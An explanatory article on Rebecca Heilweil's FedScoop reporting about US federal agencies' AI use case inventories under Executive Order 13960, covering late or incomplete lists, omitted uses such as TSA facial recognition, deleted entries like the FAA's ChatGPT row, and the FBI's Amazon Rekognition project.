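# Rebecca Heilweil's FedScoop reporting on federal agencies' AI use case inventories

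## What agencies had to disclose, and how Heilweil came to cover it

An AI use case inventory is a US federal agency's annual list of how it uses or plans to use artificial intelligence. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, first required these lists, and agencies began publishing them in 2022. Rebecca Heilweil, then a reporter at FedScoop, a news outlet covering federal government technology, started checking the lists in the summer of 2023. She and her colleagues found that many were late, incomplete, inconsistent or changed without notice. How serious those faults were depends on what the order required, which was much less than a full account of the government's AI use.

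An entry can be very short. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023), each use gets one row with three fields: a name, a summary and a "production stage". The row for "TAS Virtual Assistant" describes a chatbot that will take taxpayers' questions and point them to useful pages on the websites of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS), an IRS office that helps taxpayers who have problems with the agency. Its stage is "Initiation". The row doesn't mention a supplier, the data behind the chatbot or any testing. The level of detail varies even within the department's list, as the next row, on a chatbot for account questions, names the commercial software it runs on. The stage labels also vary. Some Treasury rows have "Operation and Maintenance", and others have "In production: less than one year".

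Other departments added columns. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* also lists the responsible bureau, so a reader can trace a project on conflicts between energy development and other priorities to the US Geological Survey.

### What Executive Order 13960 required

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2020), applies to federal agencies except the Defense Department, agencies and parts of agencies whose work is wholly within the intelligence community, and independent regulatory agencies. The largest agencies it covers are among the 24 subject to the Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act of 1990. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the 23 other than the Defense Department. One of the 23, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is an independent regulator, so being a CFO Act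 agency does not settle whether the order binds it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the inventory process, said in FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases* that small agencies first had to take part in 2023.

The CIO Council, the council of federal chief information officers, had to set the criteria and format for the inventories. Each agency then had to list its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, and do so again every year. The requirement covered AI built by an agency or its contractors, whether it stood alone or was part of a larger system, if its purpose was to advance the agency's mission, improve its decisions or give the public some specific benefit. Agencies could leave out national security systems and AI inside common commercial products, for which the order's examples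 are word processors and map navigation.

Agencies also had to check whether the AI they already used was consistent with the order's nine principles, under which AI use should be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. The accuracy principle means an agency should use a system only for the kind of use it was trained for, and the monitoring principle means there should be a way to switch off a system whose results depart from its intended use. If a system failed the check, the agency had 120 days from finishing its inventory to approve a plan to correct or retire the system. It then had to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, as far as its existing resources allowed.

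Outsiders can see little of this part of the process. The order required agencies to publish their inventories but not their correction plans, and a row like Treasury's doesn't show whether anybody ran the check. Nor can an outsider sue over it, because the order's closing section rules out any right that a private party could enforce against the government. Christie Lawrence, an affiliate of Stanford's RegLab, argued in FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem* that the order still has the force of law and that agencies must comply with its terms. On that reading, agencies had a legal duty that the public could not enforce. In December 2022 Congress put the inventory requirement into statute through the Advancing American AI Act, which is part of the legal background to *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* (Anex-Ries, 2025).

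### The full version and the public version

Each agency posts its full inventory on MAX, an internal federal information-sharing site that OMB runs and the public cannot access, and a second version on its own website. The CIO Council's 2021 instructions helped agencies separate the two by requiring them to mark each use as releasable or not, though GAO found that some inventories lacked the marking. OMB told FedScoop that an agency with no AI uses must publish a statement saying so.

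Not every agency had understood this. The National Archives, which keeps the government's records, at first told FedScoop that its list was available only on MAX and was "not open to the public". That met half of the rule, but to outsiders it looked the same as having no inventory. When FedScoop asked OMB about the decision, OMB replied that agencies must post both versions, and the Archives announced that it would publish its list, as FedScoop's *National Archives will make its AI use case inventory public* recounts.

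The 2023 instructions also made agencies responsible for getting their inventories linked on AI.gov, a government website. An agency had to email its contact in the office of the federal chief information officer to request a link. AI.gov lagged behind the agencies' own sites, so an inventory missing from it might still exist elsewhere.

This split limited what any journalist could establish. FedScoop worked from the public versions, while GAO's auditors also had the submissions to OMB. A use missing from an agency's website might therefore have been submitted to OMB through MAX and marked as not for release.

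### Research, planned uses and "sensitive" uses

Most of the later arguments over missing entries are about two exclusions. The first is for research and development. The order told agencies to list planned uses but exempted research, and these instructions overlap because much of an agency's research aims at tools it may later adopt. The drafters evidently anticipated the problem, since they added that the order's principles should inform research directed at possible future government uses, but they gave no test for when such research becomes a planned use.

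Agencies differed on which unfinished AI uses to include in their inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left out several that had featured in a July 2022 presentation for its homeland security office. A spokesperson told FedScoop they were "still in development". That is a weak reason by itself, because planned uses are also unfinished; the EPA would have needed to add that it had not decided to use the tools. The National Archives agreed to publish its list when it had only pilots. Across the government, GAO counted 516 uses marked "planned" in the inventories for fiscal year 2022, and 151 more under labels that the instructions had not offered, such as "research and design".

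A spokesperson for the Department of Energy, which runs large research laboratories, said in FedScoop's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House* that the earlier inventory had suffered from unclear guidance on where a use case ends and research begins. The 2023 instructions partly addressed this. According to OMB, they told agencies to exclude research, including any use case unlikely to become part of the agency's operations. Officials can apply that test, but they have to forecast what will happen to their own agency's project, and outsiders can check the forecast only by waiting. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) made the distinction firmer, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sorts uses into pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired.

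The second exclusion, for sensitive uses, is harder to check, because the published list looks the same whether an agency withheld a sensitive use, forgot it or never had one. The order tells agencies to list only non-sensitive uses, and then to publish that list only so far as is practicable and consistent with the protection of privacy, law enforcement, national security and "other protected information". It does not define "sensitive", so each agency decides. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a person can request a record, appeal a refusal and take the agency to court. The inventories come with no such procedure, and John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told FedScoop that the public "can't easily test those withholdings like they can under the FOIA".

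Research projects, at least, are sometimes mentioned in a presentation or press release, so a reporter can ask why the inventory omits them. FedScoop was able to question the EPA this way.

### A timetable that slipped at the first step

The order counted each deadline from the step before it. The table compares what happened with the dates that would have followed if everyone had used all the time allowed, starting from December 3, 2020.

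| Step | Time allowed | Latest date under the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO Council issues instructions | 60 days from the order | February 1, 2021 | October 2021 |
| Agencies finish inventories | 180 days from the instructions | July 31, 2021 | Dates varied by agency |
| Agencies share them with each other | 60 days from finishing | September 29, 2021 | Deadline of March 22, 2022 |
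| Agencies publish them | 120 days from finishing | November 28, 2021 | From June 2022 |

The CIO Council caused the first delay, of about eight months, and agencies had no format to fill in until October 2021. Once the instructions were out, the Council allowed little time, setting a deadline for sharing inventories on MAX slightly before the end of the 180 days the order gave agencies to prepare them.

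In FedScoop's *Ex-White House official says improved artificial intelligence inventories could help OMB guidance*, Lynne Parker, who led the interagency committee that drafted the order, attributed the poor start to its timing in the last weeks of one administration. The next administration had other priorities and never signaled to agencies that the order mattered. Parker said the first year's instructions were "trying to check a box", with little thought given to how anyone would use the inventories. Parker named three intended uses: informing the public, letting agencies learn from one another, and helping OMB write policy. By Parker's account, the first instructions served none of these especially well, and Parker suggested that OMB base its questions to agencies on those purposes.

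New instructions followed in January 2023, according to govCDOiq's *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases per EO 13960*. They repeated the exclusions and the rule of two versions but set no public deadline for agencies to submit that year's lists to MAX. When FedScoop asked about a deadline, it received only a brief summary of responsibilities under the order. Inventories were still due every year, but without a public deadline, outsiders could not call a 2023 inventory late until the year was over.

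### Heilweil and the inventory stories

Heilweil joined FedScoop in 2023 from Recode, Vox's technology site. She covered information technology and tech policy at federal agencies, including NASA and the Department of Transportation, according to Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism. Her FedScoop author page, *Rebecca Heilweil*, lists her as an investigative reporter. In September 2025 she left for the business magazine Fast Company, which hired her as a senior writer on the technology industry (Roush, 2025, *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer*). Most of her inventory stories ran between July 2023 and early 2024. They began with an entry in the Transportation Department's inventory, which FedScoop covered in *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. Stanford researchers had already described widespread lagging compliance in December 2022, but a reporter could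 ask OMB and the agency that wrote a particular entry about it.

She shared bylines with colleagues on several of these stories, which complicates the credit. *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems* (2023), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, attributes the Transportation story to her by name. Her author page lists the reports on the National Archives, on OMB's response and on changes to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. It also lists the Energy Department story, which is by Madison Alder and Rebecca Heilweil (2023), without marking it as joint work. A listing there therefore shows that Heilweil had a byline, but not whether she shared it. Where no other record settles the authorship, the accurate credit is to FedScoop.

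## The 2023 review of agencies' compliance

Parker (2023), in written testimony to a Senate committee, counted twenty departments and agencies that had catalogued their AI uses by May 10, 2023, and described those uses as "becoming increasingly transparent". That count showed only that the lists existed. FedScoop examined their contents for *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, published on August 3. It found that agencies had compiled their lists in different ways and with very different amounts of detail, and that several had apparently left out AI that was already public knowledge.

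### How FedScoop checked the inventories

The review covered more than 20 of the large CFO Act agencies. FedScoop compared their public inventories with the order, the CIO Council's instructions, and other public material such as press releases, official reports and a presentation. It also asked agencies how they had found their AI uses and whether they had updated their lists for 2023. Many agencies and the White House did not answer.

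Anyone can repeat the comparison because all the documents are public, but it cannot show how common omissions were. FedScoop did not say how many agencies had missing entries or explain how it had searched for uses disclosed elsewhere, so the examples may be the ones that were easiest to spot. The method also cannot detect omitted uses of AI that nobody had discussed in public. The article's wording reflects some of this uncertainty, referring to "apparent use cases" that agencies "seemed to exclude".

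Both outside experts in the article were already critical of agencies' compliance. John Davisson works at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had previously raised concerns about it. Christie Lawrence had helped write Stanford's audit, and *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) describes agencies' efforts as inconsistent even where they complied. Davisson's and Lawrence's comments are well informed, but they are not a second check on the article's examples.

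The review's authorship is also uncertain. *Government's adoption of AI*, FedScoop's entry for the Azbee Awards, a business-journalism prize, lists Madison Alder and Rebecca Heilweil as the reporters behind a series of 2023 pieces on the state of the inventories, but gives no byline for the review.

### Differences in detail, dates and methods

The Commerce Department gave contact information for particular uses. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) gave the date a use began and noted whether a contractor had done the work. The State Department and the Social Security Administration gave only a name, a summary and the office responsible, so a reader following up one of their entries would not know whether to look for a contract. These differences are weak evidence of noncompliance, because the order left the format to the CIO Council and an agency may have given more detail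 in the version it posted on MAX.

The findings on dates are firmer. The Department of Education told FedScoop that it had completed its first inventory in February 2023, about eleven months after the March 22, 2022 deadline for sharing inventories on MAX. Because the department itself gave the date, an innocent explanation is unlikely. The order gave agencies 120 days from completion to publish their inventories, so they had until July 20, 2022 at the latest. NASA's inventory for fiscal year 2022 is dated October 2022, so it looks late too, unless October was the date of a revision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, appeared to have no 2022 inventory.

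Compliance was less clear for 2023. The General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration said they had already updated their inventories. The Justice Department, the Interior Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did not respond to questions about updates, but they could not be considered late because there was no public deadline.

Agencies also looked for AI in different ways. At the Department of Labor, a central AI office already managed most of the uses, and the department found the rest by asking its business units. The EPA, the General Services Administration and the Education Department each sent out a "data call", asking their offices to report what they had. The Small Business Administration (SBA) went through the computer systems it tracks under a federal information-security law. A data call depends on staff recognizing a piece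 of software as AI and replying, while a search of registered systems can miss a tool that has no separate registration. Two agencies using the same AI could therefore publish lists of different lengths just because one searched more thoroughly.

Under the order, agencies also had to check their existing AI against its principles. The Labor Department, USAID and the Department of Agriculture told FedScoop that none of their uses were inconsistent with the order. The State Department said it had "a rigorous review process" and was adjusting or retiring uses as needed, but it didn't identify any that needed adjusting or retiring. In these replies, no agency explained how it had tested its uses. FedScoop concluded that it was hard to tell whether the order had helped agencies with these checks, and the replies don't support a much stronger conclusion.

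One of the clearest lapses was in a different part of the order. OPM had 45 days to list the government's rotational programs, which let employees work temporarily in other posts, and a further 180 days to report on how those programs could bring in more AI expertise. The report was therefore due in mid-July 2021. In August 2023, two years after that deadline, OPM said it could start compiling the report once it had finished collecting data.

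### AI uses missing from the lists

A missing entry is a breach only if the agency was using the AI, or planning to, when it compiled its inventory and no exclusion applied. The four examples in the August article differ a good deal on both points.

The SBA's omission is the hardest to excuse. In its May 2023 inventory, the agency said it had examined its systems and found no AI use cases. That same month, it announced on its website that it was using AI to vet loan applications, and *Inc.* magazine also covered the tool. An SBA spokesperson told FedScoop that "phase one" had focused on how the agency's offices used AI "to support their own internal operational efficiencies". The order contains no such phase. It covers AI that advances an agency's mission or improves its decisions, and vetting loan applications plausibly does both. The order also covers planned uses, so the SBA couldn't excuse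 the omission by saying the tool wasn't yet running in May. The agency might have finished its list before it decided to adopt the tool, but the spokesperson didn't say so. The reply reads more like an admission that the agency had searched too narrowly and a hint that it meant to look further.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, listed only one use of AI, a COVID-19 risk-assessment algorithm called Airport Hotspot Throughput, and omitted its facial recognition program. Most of the exclusions fit that program poorly. The agency had deployed it, so it was no longer just research, and airport facial recognition is not a common commercial product like a word processor. Some details of the program might be sensitive, but it would be odd to treat its existence as sensitive when it was already well known.

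National security is the more plausible excuse for the omission. The order excludes AI in national security systems, and the Federal Register text extends that exclusion to systems that meet a statutory definition "or as determined by the agency". TSA or its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, could have made that determination without announcing it. There is no sign that either did, and the department did not respond to FedScoop. The omission probably breached the order, but the public record isn't enough to be sure.

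HUD maintained that it had no AI use cases, but two older documents seemed to contradict it. In February 2020, researchers from Stanford and New York University submitted a study of federal algorithms to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how the government works. The study identified a prototype chatbot at HUD. HUD's own December 2020 report on its digital services said that the Federal Housing Administration, part of the department, would add an "AI chatbot" to its communication channels.

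Neither document proves that HUD had a chatbot when it declared that it had no AI. The 2020 study documented 157 use cases across 64 agencies, according to Coglianese and Fu (2023), but Sitaraman and Eyre (2023) describe its figures as counts of programs "considered or implemented". The list could therefore include a prototype that never reached the public. HUD's own report describes a plan, which the department could have dropped before it had to produce an inventory.

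But if the chatbot was live or still planned, it probably belonged on the list. Sitaraman and Eyre note that the Labor Department counted its own website's chatbot among its AI uses, so at least one other department had read the order that way. HUD didn't reply to FedScoop, which left the project's status unclear.

The projects missing from the EPA's inventory, which the agency described as "still in development", are the weakest evidence of a breach. They may have been research, and nothing in the article shows that the EPA had decided to adopt them. FedScoop used the case to illustrate how unclear the boundary between research and planned uses was, and the case supports that point well.

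Davisson argued that agencies should start by disclosing the AI they are using now. By that standard, TSA's omission matters most, because the agency was already using its program on travelers. Davisson later told FedScoop that "we really can't trust that these inventories include everything they're supposed to". That conclusion holds even if some of the four omissions were lawful, because readers of the inventories couldn't tell which ones were.

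Lawrence was more concerned with the government's ability to carry out its own rules. Lawrence told FedScoop that the order and a few other documents served as a national AI strategy because the country had no formal one, so compliance with the order mattered beyond the inventories. Lawrence argued that leaders in the White House and the agencies needed the right staff, resources and authority to do the work. Sitaraman and Eyre likewise argue that far too few people in government have expertise in AI. A staff shortage could well explain a late inventory or an incomplete search. It is a less convincing explanation for TSA, because the agency did not need AI specialists to know that it was using facial recognition.

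The reporters also missed an inventory that was already public. According to an editor's note of August 4, FedScoop updated the article to include NASA's 2023 inventory, which a NASA employee had mentioned when answering questions for another story. The updated article says that NASA had public inventories for both 2022 and 2023 but was missing from the list on AI.gov. This oversight is a reason for caution about any claim that an agency had no inventory. It matters less for the four omissions, because in those cases the reporters knew what the agency had declared.

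### What the smaller agencies said

The August 3 review covered large agencies. Over the next two weeks, the reporters also questioned smaller federal bodies. Most of their answers appeared on August 16 in *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, which FedScoop credits to Heilweil and Alder.

The National Archives provides the best evidence that a reporter's question changed what an agency did. It agreed to publish its list only after FedScoop asked OMB about the agency's decision to keep the list on MAX. By August 25, Alder and Heilweil had reported that the list included plans to use AI to fill in the descriptive data attached to records and to respond to Freedom of Information Act requests.

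This sequence is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the Archives had previously stated the opposite position. There is no account of any communication between OMB and the Archives. OMB may have told the agency to publish, or the Archives may have reread the instructions and corrected itself. OMB was already contacting agencies about the requirements, so the list might have come out eventually. The safest conclusion is that the question exposed the mistake and very likely led the Archives to publish the list sooner.

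Sheena Burrell, the National Archives' chief information officer, told FedScoop that the agency had begun pilots but had "not deployed any solutions into production yet", and was still working out how to assess its tools against the order. The inventory has stayed public since then. The current version of the *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* includes a tool in production that brings Google's Gemini model into the agency's office software.

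The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electric utility, was further behind. A spokesperson, Elizabeth Gibson, told FedScoop that the utility had compiled an "asset inventory" and was evaluating it for "both responsiveness and security", given its role in critical infrastructure. Security might justify keeping some entries private, but it doesn't explain why the utility, by its own admission, had not yet designated an official responsible for AI. The order's 30-day deadline for doing so had passed in early January 2021.

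The Selective Service System, which registers people the government might conscript, was still developing its first inventory. Its spokesperson, Micheal Migliara, said it was considering chatbots and the automation of administrative tasks, and was in the "preliminary stages" of working out what it needed. It may have had no AI uses to list, in which case the rule OMB described to FedScoop would have required it to post a statement that it did not use AI. However, 2023 was not over, and there was no public deadline for posting.

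The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had posted its inventory to MAX and was still preparing a public version. This is weak evidence of a failure to comply. The order allows 120 days between finishing an inventory and publishing it, and FedScoop didn't report when the agency had finished. The order also excludes independent regulators such as this agency, so the order itself may not have required it to produce an inventory.

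Amtrak, the passenger railroad, declined to comment on whether it had an AI inventory. FedScoop added that Amtrak was still making an inventory of its operational technology (the equipment and software that control physical machinery), which is a separate exercise. The article does not establish that the order applied to Amtrak, which is a corporation, so the refusal to comment is very weak evidence about its compliance.

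### OMB's acknowledgement

An OMB spokesperson told FedScoop in a statement that staff in the office of the federal chief information officer, the CIO Council and its counterpart for small agencies were "engaging on an ongoing basis" with agencies to clarify the instructions and "address issues with reporting".

This was an official admission that the process had problems, but OMB did not name an agency, say how many had fallen short or comment on any of the missing uses. The omissions of TSA's facial recognition and the SBA's loan vetting were still as unexplained as they had been on August 3. The spokesperson also restated the rules on publication, including the requirement that an agency without AI must say so. That did little to clarify HUD's case, since HUD had already made that declaration and the question was whether it was true.

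The article presents OMB's acknowledgement as a response to its reporting, which is accurate in that the spokesperson was answering FedScoop's questions. That doesn't show that the reporting caused the work OMB described. The phrase "on an ongoing basis" suggests that OMB had begun helping agencies earlier, and OMB didn't credit anyone outside government with prompting that help.

NASA's and OPM's inventories seem to have appeared on AI.gov only on the morning of August 16, according to a web-monitoring tool that FedScoop used. That was less than two weeks after FedScoop had pointed out NASA's absence, which suggests that its reporting may have prompted the change. But agencies had to request these links themselves, and there is no record of when NASA or OPM did so. NASA said only that it had submitted its inventory to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Davisson considered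 the delay a problem whatever its cause, because people "shouldn't have to go hunting on dozens of agency websites" to learn how the government uses AI.

FedScoop later claimed a larger effect in its Azbee Awards entry, which won a regional silver award. According to the entry, the White House eventually offered an exclusive interview about improving the inventories because the publication had "turned up the heat". This may be true, but FedScoop was describing its own influence in order to win a prize.

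One explanation OMB gave for the problems was that 2023 was the first year small agencies had to take part, and it said it was "supporting them at every level". This partly excuses the National Archives, which had misunderstood a rule in its first year, and the Selective Service System, which had barely started. It fits less well with the order, which sets the same deadlines for every agency it covers, regardless of size. It also doesn't explain the missing entries in the August 3 review, because HUD, the SBA, the EPA and the Department of Homeland Security are all CFO Act agencies and were in their second year of the process.

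## Entries that were changed, deleted or newly revealed

FedScoop also ran stories about single entries, in which reporters asked the agency what the entry meant or why it had disappeared. These stories can establish more about one tool than a survey of more than 20 agencies can, but they depend more on the agency's willingness to answer, and most of these agencies explained very little.

### ChatGPT and air traffic code

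In July 2023 the Transportation Department's inventory listed ChatGPT as a tool in current use at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the entry, the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had been using "ChatGPT in code writing assistance" for less than a year. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told FedScoop of many cases, found by Pearce's research group, in which such models produced buggy or insecure code. Pearce said it would be a concern if FAA programmers used that code without testing it properly, especially in safety-critical software.

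When Heilweil asked about the entry, the FAA denied using ChatGPT "in any of its systems, including air traffic systems" and said the entry "was made in error". The department removed it. The denial doesn't fully address the entry, because a programmer can ask a chatbot for help with code without the chatbot becoming part of any FAA system. The FAA never said what the error was. Somebody had filled in an office, a purpose and a stage, so a simple slip seems unlikely. An employee's private experiment, reported as an official use, would explain the entry better, but there is no direct evidence of one.

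In February 2024 FedScoop reported on the entry again in *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show*, using emails it had obtained through public records requests. The emails showed that the incident had caught the attention of Conrad Stosz, a White House official who directed AI work for the federal chief information officer's staff at OMB. FedScoop did not report what Stosz did about it. The department repeated its denial and still would not explain how the error had happened.

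FedScoop's records requests also produced an August 2023 presentation by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. MITRE had studied ways to transcribe and analyze conversations between pilots and air traffic controllers. At the end of the project, it briefly tried ChatGPT on parts of those conversations and found the results "surprisingly good". The department told FedScoop that this work was unrelated to the deleted row, which concerned writing code. The presentation shows that a contractor had tested ChatGPT on an FAA problem at about the time the FAA was denying any use of it in its systems. The test does not contradict that denial, because it was not part of an FAA system.

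### A chatbot for public comments on pipeline rules

The same Transportation inventory had a row for the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates the transport of dangerous materials. Heilweil covered it, with help from Madison Alder, in FedScoop's *Pipeline safety agency's proposed pilot for ChatGPT in rulemaking raises questions*. According to the row, ChatGPT would judge the sentiment and relevance of public comments on proposed rules, summarize and catalog the comments, and pick out duplicates. The row described the project as a pilot that was "planned" and "not in production".

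PHMSA told FedScoop that it was not using generative AI "to influence the rulemaking process" and did not plan to. That is hard to reconcile with an inventory entry marked "planned". The agency might have meant it was only exploring the idea, in which case the label was wrong. Or it might have thought sorting comments does not influence a rule, which is a weak position if officials read only the comments the software marks as relevant.

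Ben Winters, then an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told FedScoop that a relevance filter could make an agency miss a point it had not considered before. He also objected that ChatGPT was inaccurate and had outdated knowledge. The second objection was about the models of 2023, but the first also applies to better models, because somebody still has to decide what counts as relevant.

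By February 2024, PHMSA had changed its account, saying the project had not involved ChatGPT but had used "Azure OpenAI Generative LLM version 3.5", an OpenAI model supplied through Microsoft's cloud service. It also disclosed an agreement with a contractor, Incentive Technology Group, worth several hundred thousand dollars, to explore generative AI pilots. ChatGPT had launched on a GPT-3.5 model, so the correction might affect who handles the data but does little to answer Winters. PHMSA didn't explain whether the inventory had named the wrong product or described a separate project.

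In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the Transportation Department intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues, "We want good enough." At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. One employee who attended recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Another staff member, who had been briefed on the work, said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished FAA rule.

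There is no evidence that the 2023 pilot grew into this plan. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, told ProPublica that the plan was not in the works when Horton left in August 2025. PHMSA had limited its 2023 denial to "at this time", so the later plan doesn't prove the denial false, though it shows how quickly an agency's assurance about AI can go out of date.

### The State Department's closed pilot

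The State Department's inventory listed a project that no longer existed. The entry described a use called "forecasting", which the department had applied to "COVID cases as well as violent events in relation to tweets". A spokesperson told Heilweil that the department had dropped the pilot, which had tested for a statistical link between social media activity abroad and the activity of violent extremist groups. This reply, published in FedScoop's *State Department shutters AI-based project that aimed to forecast violence and COVID-19*, gave the public more information about the project's purpose than the inventory did.

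The department would not say why it ended the pilot, how accurate the forecasts were or whether outside companies helped build the system. If the pilot ended because it failed the order's check on existing AI, it would be a rare visible example of the order working. But it might equally have ended because the forecasts were useless or the money ran out.

The row stayed up until 2024, when the department deleted it along with eight others. Heilweil and Caroline Nihill contributed to a colleague's FedScoop story on the deletions, *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*. Two of the nine deleted rows duplicated entries that stayed on the list, and another two described the same survey-analysis pilot under different offices, so only six tools were removed from the list altogether. Besides the forecasting pilot and the survey tool, these were a system for testing Facebook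 advertisements, two tools for analyzing audiences or media coverage, and a pilot that used verified images to confirm the delivery of foreign aid in conflict areas.

Removing duplicates needs little explanation, and in 2023 a closed pilot arguably didn't belong on a list of current and planned uses. But about a week earlier, OMB had issued draft guidance telling agencies to mark retired uses instead of deleting them. The State Department did not respond to FedScoop, and OMB declined to comment. Of the six tools, only the forecasting pilot had a public explanation, which the department had given a year earlier because a reporter asked.

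### Homeland Security and the use of archived pages

*Homeland Security reveals new AI use cases — and removes references to others*, an August 2023 story that FedScoop lists under Heilweil's name, reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had added some uses to its inventory and removed others. FedScoop found the changes by comparing archived web copies of the inventory.

If a saved copy of an inventory includes an entry and the next copy doesn't, the agency removed the entry between the two dates. The closer together the copies are, the more precisely a reporter can date the change. An agency can't easily dispute the removal, because anyone can look at the same copies.

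The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts keeps a copy of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) stamped 12:32 p.m. on January 13, 2025. One entry describes how DHS employees may use commercial generative AI to write code, which is nearly the same use that the FAA had disavowed. The copy shows that the entry was public at that time, but not when DHS added it, how many employees wrote code this way or whether they still do.

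Archived copies of an inventory can show that an entry was deleted, but not why. The FAA said it had removed a mistake, while some of the State Department's deletions were duplicates and one was a closed pilot. These deletions all look the same in an archive, as would the deletion of a tool that the agency still used but had decided was too sensitive to list. To learn the reason, a reporter has to ask the agency or obtain its internal records.

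Archived pages don't show uses that an agency never listed. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the DHS inspector general found in February 2025 that DHS had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including the facial recognition system used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS's lists therefore probably had larger gaps than a comparison of public pages could reveal.

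DHS was still making unexplained changes in July 2026, when other reporters compared its updated inventory with the January version for FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS had deleted the entry for AskTSA, a tool that helped staff sort and summarize travelers' questions, without giving a reason. It had marked four other uses as retired, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. Because DHS recorded those retirements, the AskTSA deletion is harder to explain as its usual practice.

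Some of the less obvious changes were more important. Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travelers as high-impact, without justifying the decision, and erased the details of its safeguards. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", though DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. Under OMB's rules, small and short pilots can be exempt from the minimum safeguards, so the label affects whether ICE has to apply them. ICE also erased the safeguard fields for the plate reader, but these had contained only "in-progress", so the public lost little information.

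In January, DHS marked an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July version of its inventory gave June 2025 as the date ICE began using it. Unless the new date is a mistake, ICE had been using the tool for about seven months when DHS told the public it was not in use.

### The FBI and Amazon Rekognition

Entries could also appear without notice. In January 2024 FedScoop found that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project called "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr". Rekognition is an image and video analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that can compare faces. According to the entry, the project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to adapt the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos it had lawfully acquired. The entry did not mention facial recognition,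 though "other identifying information" could include it.

FedScoop had to work out when DOJ added the entry. *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* explains that the entry was missing from an earlier DOJ inventory and from the consolidated inventory posted on AI.gov in September 2023. DOJ's page was dated October 2013, seven years before the order, so its date did not help. DOJ most likely added the entry between September and January, or slightly earlier if the consolidated inventory relied on older submissions.

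DOJ answered "Yes" when its form asked whether the project was consistent with Executive Order 13960, yet it listed both the AI techniques and the source of the training data as "to be determined, in collaboration with AWS". It is hard to see how the FBI could have checked that the use matched the system's training, as the order's accuracy principle requires, without knowing what the training data was. The project's early stage does not fully excuse this, because DOJ gave the same answers for an Amazon translation service that the FBI had already used on a set of data.

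FedScoop asked whether the FBI could use facial recognition through Project Tyr, why it wanted to detect nudity and whether it had set any limits. A DOJ spokesperson described the department's new Emerging Technologies Board but answered none of these questions. The FBI declined to comment. It also remained unclear whether the project was related to a test of Rekognition's face matching that the FBI had begun in 2018, according to a 2019 Nextgov report.

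The entry attracted attention because Amazon had announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, and had extended it indefinitely in May 2021. A day after FedScoop published its story, Amazon replied that any suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was "false" and that nothing in the entry indicated a breach. On the evidence of the entry alone, Amazon was right, because Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces, such as searching images for weapons.

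By 2024, Amazon was describing its moratorium more narrowly. Computer Weekly quotes the 2020 announcement as covering "police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology". In its 2024 statement, Amazon described a ban on police departments using the "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations. That leaves out other kinds of face analysis, and it is not clear that Amazon counts the FBI as a police department. Matt Cagle, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, told FedScoop that DOJ's use of Rekognition for facial recognition would be a potential "civil rights nightmare", but the inventory entry does not show that DOJ used it that way.

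Later, Computer Weekly and another FedScoop story described the FBI as using Rekognition, but the entry shows only that the bureau had started a project to adapt it.

DOJ's 2025 inventory bears more directly on Amazon's moratorium. *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, a February 2026 FedScoop story by Miranda Nazzaro, reports that the US Marshals Service was considering Rekognition for its prisoner database. The software would index the database's existing faces and compare new ones with them, to avoid creating two records for one person. This is plainly face comparison, but it may fall outside the moratorium because keeping prisoner records in order is not obviously a criminal investigation. Amazon did not comment on whether the moratorium applies. DOJ classed the use as high-impact and not yet deployed, and left every risk management field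 blank.

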